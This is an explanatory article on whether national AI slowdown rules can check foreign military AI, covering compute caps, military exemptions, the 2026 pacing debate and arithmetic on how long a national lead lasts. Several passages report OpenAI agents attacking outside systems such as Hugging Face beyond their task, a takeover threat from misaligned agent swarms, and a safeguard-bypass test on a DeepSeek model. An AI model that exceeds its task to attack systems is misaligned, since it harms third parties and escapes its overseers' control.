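# Whether slowdown rules in one country can stop military AI development abroad

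## What a national slowdown rule is and whom it binds

A slowdown rule is a law, regulation or binding commitment that limits how fast developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may make their models more capable. Proposals for such rules concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Supporters argue that these models' capability is growing faster than anyone's ability to make them safe. The standard objection is that a law binds only the country that passes it, so foreign armed forces will keep developing AI. Nearly all the debate concerns China and the United States, whose companies build the strongest models, but the same objection applies to any country considering slowing down alone.

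The best-known proposal of 2026 would slow AI development without halting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines pacing as developing AI below maximum speed so that safety work can keep up, while training and technical progress continue. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes his push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

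### What a rule could limit

The easiest thing to cap is compute, the computing power (chiefly advanced chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run their models. The arithmetic operations used to train a frontier model can be counted, and the chips that perform them fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity, so a regulator has something physical to inspect. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already uses such a count. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) is presumed to belong to a stricter class, and its developer must do extra testing, report incidents and take security measures. The Act lets developers exceed that number, but a slowdown rule would make it a limit, perhaps one that rises each year. Because methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a better model every year, so nobody can say in advance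 how much a cap would slow progress.

A legislature could instead limit research, either by capping what a company spends on it or by fixing the share of its chips that may go to developing new models rather than serving customers of existing ones. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) list this split as one possible standard, alongside capability thresholds and the allocation of compute, and note that the industry has not yet agreed on any of them. A limit on research would cover the work of building new AI systems that a cap on training misses, because a company can use large amounts of compute for that work without starting a large training run. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement.

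Release rules require a finished model to pass certain tests before it is released. They delay public access but do much less to slow the laboratory, which can use the stronger, unreleased model internally to help develop the next one.

The most direct rule would limit the rate of capability gain. A company might have to stop at a certain level of hacking ability, for example, until outsiders had confirmed that its safeguards worked. This rule targets what people worry about, but capability can't be measured by metering electricity. Enforcement would require tests, access to unreleased models and a way to verify that developers are keeping to the limit. Singer calls the science of such verification nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

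### Whom it reaches

A state can enforce any of these limits on companies that operate in its territory, on data centres there, whoever rents them, and on goods and services exported from it. It can also set terms for foreign companies that want to sell in its market, as the EU does. These powers don't cover a Chinese laboratory that trains on its own chips in China and serves only the Chinese government. Export controls, which ban or require licences for foreign sales of chips, chipmaking tools and rented compute, extend a state's reach somewhat. They restrict what the laboratory can buy, but not how it may use what it has.

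A company that promises to slow down binds only itself, and Leicht warns that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer does not slow down. A law has the advantage of also binding developers that would otherwise carry on, but only those within the country.

A slowdown rule affects armed forces less directly than companies, because companies build the frontier models and militaries mostly buy or adapt them. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since quarrelled in public, but Singer describes American AI companies as central collaborators in national security and includes Anthropic among those whose systems the government is building into its own work. A military can also use a model without a contract if the developer publishes its trained parameters. Any army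 with enough chips can run such an open-weight model and retrain it for its own purposes.

A slowdown rule affects the home country's forces by delaying the next model they get from their suppliers. It affects foreign forces only to the extent that their suppliers depend on the country that has slowed. Much military AI, at home and abroad, falls outside the rule because software that steers a drone or identifies vehicles in satellite images can run on small specialised models, far below any threshold that a frontier rule would set.

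### Military exemptions

A country can limit its AI companies while exempting its own armed forces. The EU's AI Act does not limit the pace of AI development, but it shows how legislators write such an exemption. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. According to the Act's preamble, the exclusion is justified because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force.

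The Act exempts only systems that are exclusively military. It still covers a system sold to both armies and hospitals, and it covers a military system once someone puts it to civilian use. A general-purpose model on open sale is clearly not exclusively military, so its developer remains bound even if a defence ministry is among the customers.

A military exemption only partly addresses the fear that a slowdown means disarming oneself. The army does not have to switch off its systems or stop improving them, and it may go on buying, adapting and deploying. But the exemption cannot supply a model that nobody has built. If the best software comes from companies under a slowdown rule, the forces can use whatever those companies have, though it will be older than it would otherwise have been.

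Legislators could close the gap by exempting frontier development whenever the customer is the defence ministry. A company could then continue at full speed under a defence contract, and the rule would slow only its civilian work. Foreign governments would have little reason to see that as restraint. The rule would also add little safety, because the dangers that worry supporters of pacing come from the model's capability, regardless of who pays for it.

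### How the question became urgent in September 2026

Calls to slow AI go back at least to 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about their dangers in the time gained. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and many others. It had 1,171 signatories at one count and, according to Leicht and Singer, nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They observed that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

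Two things persuaded Amodei to go further. By his account, AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning, which Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, treat as the prompt for what followed. Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX (which now owns the AI company xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction. Berkowitz, who reconstructed the day, cautioned that it remained to be seen whether the four agreed on what "slow" means.

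The immediate objections were about China. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. That Sunday, Trump told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," though he allowed that "we can put guardrails" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium because he said China would overtake the United States, and he said that a hasty attempt by Congress to regulate would lose the race. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) found that Congress as a whole was divided and inactive.

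The companies could in theory have slowed down anyway, but Huamani and Chan list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition as obstacles. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also violate antitrust law, and Leicht notes that some people think the president could use that law to stop them.

### What exists in December 2026

No American law limits the pace of frontier development. Washington instead has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. The one-page document mentions the possibility of later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating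 ambition*. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was "a start".

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord's four parts. Each company agrees to have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive fields such as biology and that block cyberattacks. A dedicated team will run the controls, an outside auditor will check that they work, and an independent board committee will oversee both. In early December the companies promised to have the team and the auditor in place and publish a timetable for the controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

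A company could keep every promise in the Accord and still train as fast as its chips allow. The Accord matters to pace mainly because it may produce auditors, whom a slowdown rule would also need.

A second voluntary scheme, which grew out of an executive order of 2 June 2026, covers the release of models. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on a personal blog, says that it lets companies give the government advanced models for testing up to 30 days before public release. That could delay a launch by a few weeks. The details are hard to check because the administration had not published the framework by 9 September, when a group of policy advocates asked it to do so in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Anthropic has committed to admitting outside evaluators who would work alongside its staff and could verify a limit on pace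 if there were one.

### Three different claims

People who say that a national slowdown rule is no use against foreign military AI may mean that the rule cannot stop such AI, cannot even slow it, or makes matters worse by letting rivals overtake the country that adopts the rule. People switch between these claims, often within a sentence, but each claim needs different evidence.

A national rule cannot stop military AI development abroad because it does not apply outside the country's jurisdiction, and hardly anyone disputes this. Amodei's own plan includes a step for coordinating with authoritarian governments because rules within democracies do not bind those governments. This limit does little to settle whether a slowdown rule is worthwhile, since a law against burglary does not stop all burglary either, and its supporters never said it would.

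Whether a rule can *slow* foreign military AI is a question of fact. It depends on how much foreign laboratories rely on the chips, published research and open-weight models of the country that slows, and on the outputs of its closed models, which a rival can use to train a cheaper imitation (a technique called distillation). If they rely heavily on these, a slowdown in the leading country will slow them too. It also depends on whether foreign governments would spend less, or more, once the leading country slowed down.

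Johnson and Sacks were claiming that rivals will *overtake* a country that slows down, and this is the most serious claim. It depends on the lead, meaning how far one country is ahead of another, which analysts measure in months of progress or as a ratio of compute. Amodei accepts a conditional form of the claim, in which democracies can slow down without being overtaken, but by no more than their lead.

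Some invented figures show how the last two claims interact. Suppose the leading country is eight months of progress ahead, both countries would normally advance at the same speed, and a rule halves the leader's speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month, and the rival catches up after 16 months. If the rule also slows the rival by a quarter, because the rival relied partly on the leader's work, catching up takes 32 months. If it slows the rival by half, the lead never shrinks. A rule can therefore slow a foreign rival and still let it overtake, so a prediction of overtaking requires estimates of the lead, how long the rule would last, and how much the rival depends on the leader. This arithmetic covers only AI models, and extending it to military strength requires assuming that the country with the better model gets the stronger military from it.

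## The case that slowing alone hands the advantage to foreign militaries

Politicians usually make this case in a sentence or two on television. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI has great military value.
2. Foreign governments know this and want it for their own forces.
3. A slowdown rule in one country does not bind them.
4. Nothing else would stop them either.
5. A country that loses its lead pays heavily for it and may never get the lead back.
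6. Slowing alone is therefore futile, because foreign military AI goes ahead anyway, and dangerous, because the country that slowed ends up weaker than its rivals.

The third premise is a plain fact about jurisdiction. The others need support, and few people hold all of them in their strongest form.

### Why rivals would carry on

Dario Amodei, now the best-known advocate of pacing, has argued for the first two premises as well as anyone. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, he compared the AI that companies were trying to build to a new country of ten million people, each as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in every field. He expected it to speed up its owner's economy and science and to help armed forces control drone swarms and analyse intelligence. If the United States and China were level, he said, it would be rational for both to push on, because the economic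 and military value was so great. How much of that value armies can use is disputed, and The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* estimates that they need years rather than months to absorb AI.

Amodei also argued for the fourth premise in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay in which he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He argued that the method for building a powerful system is simple and requires little more than data and computing power. If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" because the technology was worth too much to them. He also saw no way to enforce a halt.

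Amodei had explained the enforcement problem to ChinaTalk a year earlier. One law can bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so each knows the others must follow it, but no authority can bind the United States and China in the same way. As he understood it, American officials who had tried to discuss AI safety with China had met little interest. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, and that only compelling evidence of a danger to every country could achieve much more.

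Even friendly governments may not follow a country that stops. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments responded to the September proposals by saying that halting AI was not an option. Halting is a stronger measure than pacing, though. Some opponents of a slowdown also think rivals can make useful deals. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI but said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, needed to "make commitments to one another" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). If such commitments can work, the fourth premise is too strong.

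### A lead that nobody can regain

The argument depends most on the fifth premise. In *The AI danger that matters most*, a Washington Post column, Marc Thiessen (2026) compares AI with the nuclear arms race and concludes that falling behind is far more dangerous now. Had the Soviet Union pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, he writes, the United States could have caught up by building missiles faster. That may not work with AI, because better AI helps to build better AI. The leading country then also improves faster, and the one behind cannot catch up.

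Thiessen takes this point from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons. Brose speaks of "losing a lead that is never recoverable". He wants the United States to be as careful with AI as possible, but says it cannot slow down.

Recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead in AI capability into a very large one. As a hypothetical example, suppose two countries follow the same path, six months apart. While capability doubles every year, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI then speeds up the leader's research so much that capability doubles every month, its models will be 64 times as capable as the follower's after six months, which might be enough to decide a war.

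The follower in this example is still only six months behind and will reach each level six months after the leader. Self-improvement alone doesn't make the lead permanent. The leader would have to use its six months to stop the follower, perhaps by disabling its data centres, or the follower would have to lack something it could not make or buy, such as enough chips. A follower that can steal or imitate the leader's models may also skip some of the path and narrow the gap. Brose's claim is plausible under some conditions, but much less certain than he makes it sound. If he is right, it matters a great deal who is ahead when self-improvement takes hold, and a month's delay at that point would do far more harm to a country's position than a month's delay in 2023.

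Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win not only by reaching superintelligence first but also by publishing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. China is already ahead in open-weight models. Users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, and Leavy thinks its spread through the developing world gives China great leverage. He objects that Amodei's plan would make American open-weight models almost impossible, because it requires that someone be able to withdraw a dangerous model, and nobody can withdraw one that has been published. This is a reason to worry about influence and dependence, but it has little direct bearing on armies, since a foreign military can download an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one.

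### What Trump and Johnson said

*Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when President Trump was asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. It adds that he thought winning would itself help to deal with the risks. The next day he wrote on Truth Social of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Reuters, *Trump says there is a 'sick conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026).

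Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected that same day to Amodei's call for the United States to curb Chinese AI. Hsiao found Chinese state media calling the slowdown an American strategy of containment. But both were responding to a proposal that combined an American slowdown with curbs on Chinese AI, so their objections are weak evidence of how Beijing would view a slowdown without the curbs.

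Johnson warned that losing the edge to China would endanger national security, but he also doubted that Congress could write a good rule. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress knew less about the technology than they did.

Yet Johnson had no objection to the companies slowing down voluntarily. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he told Reuters and other reporters on 15 September. David Sacks had already dared them to do so. Their position is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because a rival gains as much from a voluntary slowdown by American companies as from one that Congress orders. Either the two men expected the companies not to slow down, or they objected to government orders more than to a slower pace.

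### The argument before 2026

Critics raised the same objection to the first prominent call for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a US government commission on AI and national security, told the Australian Financial Review that a pause would benefit China. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, opposed it because potential adversaries overseas would not stop. Both men assumed that laboratories in rival countries would ignore the letter, although it was addressed to them too.

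That summer the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest single risk of AI was China winning global dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how he and other technology executives spread this view. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Transformer points out that the people promoting this view benefit from it. Andreessen invests in AI companies, Scale AI sold to both AI developers and the Pentagon, and Brose's company sells weapons that use AI. They may still be right about China, but their word alone isn't enough to judge how large the threat is.

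Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people, made the most detailed version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Huge numbers of automated researchers might then make a decade of progress in methods in a year or less. To show what such a jump could mean in war, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army and lost few of its own soldiers. He thought a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive.

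Aschenbrenner also took the danger from AI itself seriously. He wanted the United States to lead by years, partly so that it could use some of that time to work on safety. He feared that if a rival were only a couple of months behind, nobody would dare to pause for safety checks.

### Who has changed position

Amodei has changed his position the most. He called a substantial slowdown untenable in January 2026 and proposed a slowdown in September. He changed his mind about whether companies in the democracies could and should slow down together, but not about China, which he still wants to stay ahead of. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis support a coordinated slowdown. Musk was partly returning to an earlier position, since he had signed the 2023 letter.

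Schmidt and Wang instead retreated from trying to win outright. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, they argued against a crash American programme to build superintelligence first, because they expected rivals to respond with sabotage. Their argument does not support the United States slowing alone.

Trump and Johnson have moved towards oversight of AI without agreeing to slow its development. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), a transcript of his remarks on 29 September, Johnson praised the voluntary White House Accord but listed keeping the American lead over China among the things policy had to balance.

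### Whether the conclusion follows

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies. He then suggested that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to make its own systems safe. These statements are consistent, because the risk of China jumping ahead does not by itself show that a country with a large lead should never slow down.

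Even if the first four premises are true, one country's rule is futile only if it was meant to stop military AI abroad. Supporters of a slowdown mainly want to reduce the danger from their own country's models, and the rule may still do that. To show that slowing is also dangerous, an opponent must add the premise that it would use up the country's lead.

A country that is six months ahead of a rival and slows to half speed for a year gives up six months of progress. How much of its lead remains depends heavily on the rival's speed, as in these invented figures, which give the lead in months of progress at the leader's normal speed.

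| Rival's speed, compared with the leader's normal speed | Lead after a year without a slowdown | Lead after a year at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 100% | 6 months | None |
| 120% | 3.6 months | 2.4 months behind |

The last row supports a warning in Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* that comparing two countries at a single moment hides how fast each is progressing. A leader facing a faster rival eventually loses its lead even if it never slows down. Whether a country slows down therefore doesn't determine on its own whether it stays ahead.

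Opponents of a slowdown also have to explain what a lead would achieve. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when wars also depend on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This is difficult for anyone who relies on the fifth premise, because as AI becomes able to do more by itself, a lead becomes more valuable but losing control of the system that provides it becomes more harmful.

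The decision therefore also depends on how dangerous the technology is. For example, a slowdown might cut the chance of a catastrophic accident from 10% to 7% but raise the chance that a rival gains lasting military dominance from 5% to 15%. If those are the only stakes, slowing makes sense only if the accident would be more than about 3.3 times as bad as the dominance. Someone who expects the accident to kill everyone may accept that trade, while someone who thinks the risk of an accident is tiny will not. Opponents of a slowdown have a strong point that if the rival races on, its models may cause the accident, so one country's restraint can lower the risk only so far.

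They can also reply that nobody knows these numbers well enough to rely on them. China has models that it has not released, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than it looks, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief. Apparent leads can also shrink quickly. Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* describes how American companies seemed comfortably ahead for months until a wave of Chinese releases narrowed their lead. A government that slowed down because it overestimated its lead might discover the mistake only after being overtaken. If Brose is right, it could never recover, whereas a government that kept going unnecessarily could still slow down later.

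This is the opponents' best reply, and it justifies caution about any slowdown that relies on a precise estimate of the lead. But it does not show that racing is the safe choice. A government cannot slow down later if it has lost control of a dangerous model, so either mistake might be permanent. Fear of falling behind can also rest on a bad estimate, as it did in the missile race Thiessen uses for comparison. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles and pressed for a faster build-up. By late 1961 satellite photographs had helped to show that the United States was ahead.

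## The case that a leading country can slow down without losing its lead

Some supporters of a slowdown agree with its critics that rivals will keep developing AI, that AI has great military value and that falling behind would be dangerous. But they argue that a leading country can give up some of its lead to make its own models safer, provided it speeds up again before its rivals catch up.

### Amodei's plan

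In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps that need not happen strictly in order. The first would give outside evaluators at every frontier company the same kind of continuing access that employees have, and Anthropic has already committed to it. The evaluators, from organisations such as the non-profit METR, would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. This step would not slow development by itself, but any limit on pace would depend on it.

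In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects this to require government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third step, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

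Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead because he worries about China overtaking them. Bauschard reports his view that if projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pulled ahead, they would run the risks that American companies were taking care to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, Amodei writes, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

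He wants the time for work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

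### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leading country is *L* months of progress ahead and runs at a fraction *s* of its rival's pace. The lead then shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month, so it lasts

*L* / (1 − *s*) months.

A country with a six-month lead stays ahead for six months if it halts completely, twelve months if it works at half its rival's pace, and 24 months at three-quarters of that pace. If it slows only to its rival's pace, it keeps its lead indefinitely.

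A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gives no extra time for safety work. After 12 months at half pace, the leader has made six months of progress, so it is six months behind where it would have been at full pace. After 24 months at three-quarters pace, it has made 18 months of progress and is again six months behind. If both countries would otherwise advance equally fast, the total delay before the rival draws level is always *L*, which is Amodei's limit in another form. The pace determines only when the leader uses up that delay, but the timing matters because researchers may learn more from a month of safety work on a model that can do real damage than from a month on a weaker one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees this control over timing as the attraction of pacing over a pause, though he adds that nobody has settled how it would work.

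In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. A slowdown that used up the whole lead would last six to nine months, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, and would leave the United States level with China. Keeping three months of the lead would shorten the slowdown to three to six months.

The formula assumes that the rival's pace does not depend on the leader's. *America First* describes it as very plausible that pacing American models would also slow open-weight models elsewhere, which would make the lead last longer. But a rival could instead speed up because it sees an opening or feels threatened.

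### Enlarging the lead first

Amodei's calculation would hold if the lead were larger, and his company had already published a plan for getting a larger one. In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability. They would have to stop Chinese laboratories from obtaining American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and from using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

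The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, governments have closed these loopholes, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release in 2028. In the other, governments have left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces.

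Anthropic argued in this paper that a large lead helps safety, though it did not propose a slowdown and wanted democracies to adopt AI faster. When the race is close, it said, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expected safety talks with China to go better if the United States was well ahead.

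Anthropic cited as evidence that Chinese laboratories take less care the fact that only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about China leading, but they don't show that a close race causes carelessness. American companies also compete with one another, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the United States was ahead.

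Anthropic has good grounds for thinking that China is short of chips. It cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. However, the lead of 12 to 24 months is a forecast for 2028, so a slowdown that starts in 2027 cannot rely on it. The lead also depends on governments adopting measures that would, in addition, protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors.

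### A lead in compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States already has enough of a lead to slow down if the lead is measured in compute instead of months. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines only how it would affect American security. The rule he considers might cap the compute that laboratories use for research while letting them keep deploying their existing models.

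He says the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, though Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven. Several companies share the American total, so a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The gap is much wider for some firms. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

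Parrack then estimates how much extra compute speeds up research. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers, but its speed doesn't rise in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of another does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If speed rises with the square root of compute, doubling a laboratory's research compute makes it about 1.4 times as fast.

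If he is right, an American laboratory could slow to just over half its full speed and still match its Chinese counterpart's speed. In the formula above, *s* would then be 1 and the lead would never run out. The laboratory would need only about 29% of its research compute and could use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Parrack also suggests that the United States could set its research spending at twice China's, which would slow it down but still extend its lead.

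A country with more chips can also use its remaining compute to run more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China puts half a unit into research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack thinks this would let the United States field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) supports part of this reasoning. It argues that China can build competitive models with less total compute, since even American companies have used only a fraction of theirs to train frontier models, but that China cannot deploy AI as broadly or experiment with as many approaches.

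A 17-to-1 advantage in chips does not translate into an equal advantage in military strength, though, since wars also depend on factories and logistics. Anthropic itself warns that China could make up for having less capable models by integrating AI more quickly into its economy and security services.

The estimate of 1.9 is also hard to reconcile with the size of the American lead. If American laboratories advanced 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead would grow by almost eleven months every year, yet it is still only six to nine months. Either Chinese laboratories are making up the difference, perhaps by imitating American models or using chips that the totals miss, or compute matters less than Parrack supposes. His estimate compares research by equally capable laboratories, but a follower has the easier task of reproducing what someone else has shown to be possible. An American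 laboratory that slowed to China's research speed might therefore still lose ground, at least until China had less to imitate.

Parrack adds that pacing may not slow development much in the long run because it could prevent setbacks. In 2026 failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack's argument is plausible, but one company's experience in one year can't show how often haste causes such setbacks. A national rule also delays every company, not only the one whose accident forced it to pause.

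### Safety rules cost much less than a slowdown

People sometimes defend a slowdown by pointing out that safety regulation is cheap. The best-known estimate comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), which looks at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results to the government.

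Alexander guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay mattered more, so he raised the figure to 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for the rules he expected campaigners to seek next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best without these rules, a 2% rise in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times as large.

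Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years. If multiplying compute by a given factor always takes the same amount of time, a 2% difference in compute amounts to only three to six days. Relaxing export controls would matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips and ten times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. If the US government allows sales of advanced chips to China, the projected ratio falls to about two.

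Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that a company cannot keep compliance separate from the rest of its work. Facebook's legal department is about 2.5% of its workforce, but it slows the company by much more than that. The comparison is loose, and the reply does not measure the effect at an AI laboratory, but it identifies a weakness in Alexander's method, which counts money when delay may matter more. If a required test holds up each new model by a month, and work on the next one has to wait, the company loses a month of its lead however little the test costs.

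Neither side of that exchange was discussing a rule meant to slow development. Alexander's figure covers rules that let companies train as fast as they can, and he accepts that much stronger rules might one day threaten the American position. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose one of those stronger rules in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and companies would have to reduce the share they use for research on more capable models. In the paper's illustration, that share drops from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers.

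Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway speed-up as AI improves itself, by a year. That is 60 to 120 times as long as the three to six days implied by Alexander's figures, so his estimate is no evidence that a substantial slowdown would use up little of a country's lead. Larsen and Dean also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. A country can therefore keep its lead through a slowdown that is still too short to make it safe.

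### If China pools its chips

Parrack considers three ways his argument might fail. China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail during a slowdown, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling matters because his nine-to-one advantage is between countries, while his research speeds are for single laboratories. Beijing could order its companies to work together, but antitrust law might stop American companies from doing so.

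A rough calculation of how much this matters assumes that an American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of each of four equal Chinese laboratories and a six-month lead, measured in months of progress at a single Chinese laboratory's pace. It also assumes that all five laboratories normally spend 64% of their compute on research, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

| American laboratory | Against one Chinese laboratory | Against four that pool their compute |
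|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Lead grows | Lead lasts nearly four years |
| Research capped at 15% of compute | Lead lasts more than five years | Lead lasts under six months |

The cap looks almost harmless in the first column but reckless in the second, which probably overstates the danger. Rival companies would take time to merge their staff, software and data centres, and other governments might notice them trying. The United States could also respond by lifting its cap or letting its own companies pool. If both countries pooled everything, nine times the compute would make American research about three times as fast. A slowdown rule that depends on the United States being able to respond should set out in advance who may lift the cap and what evidence of pooling they need.

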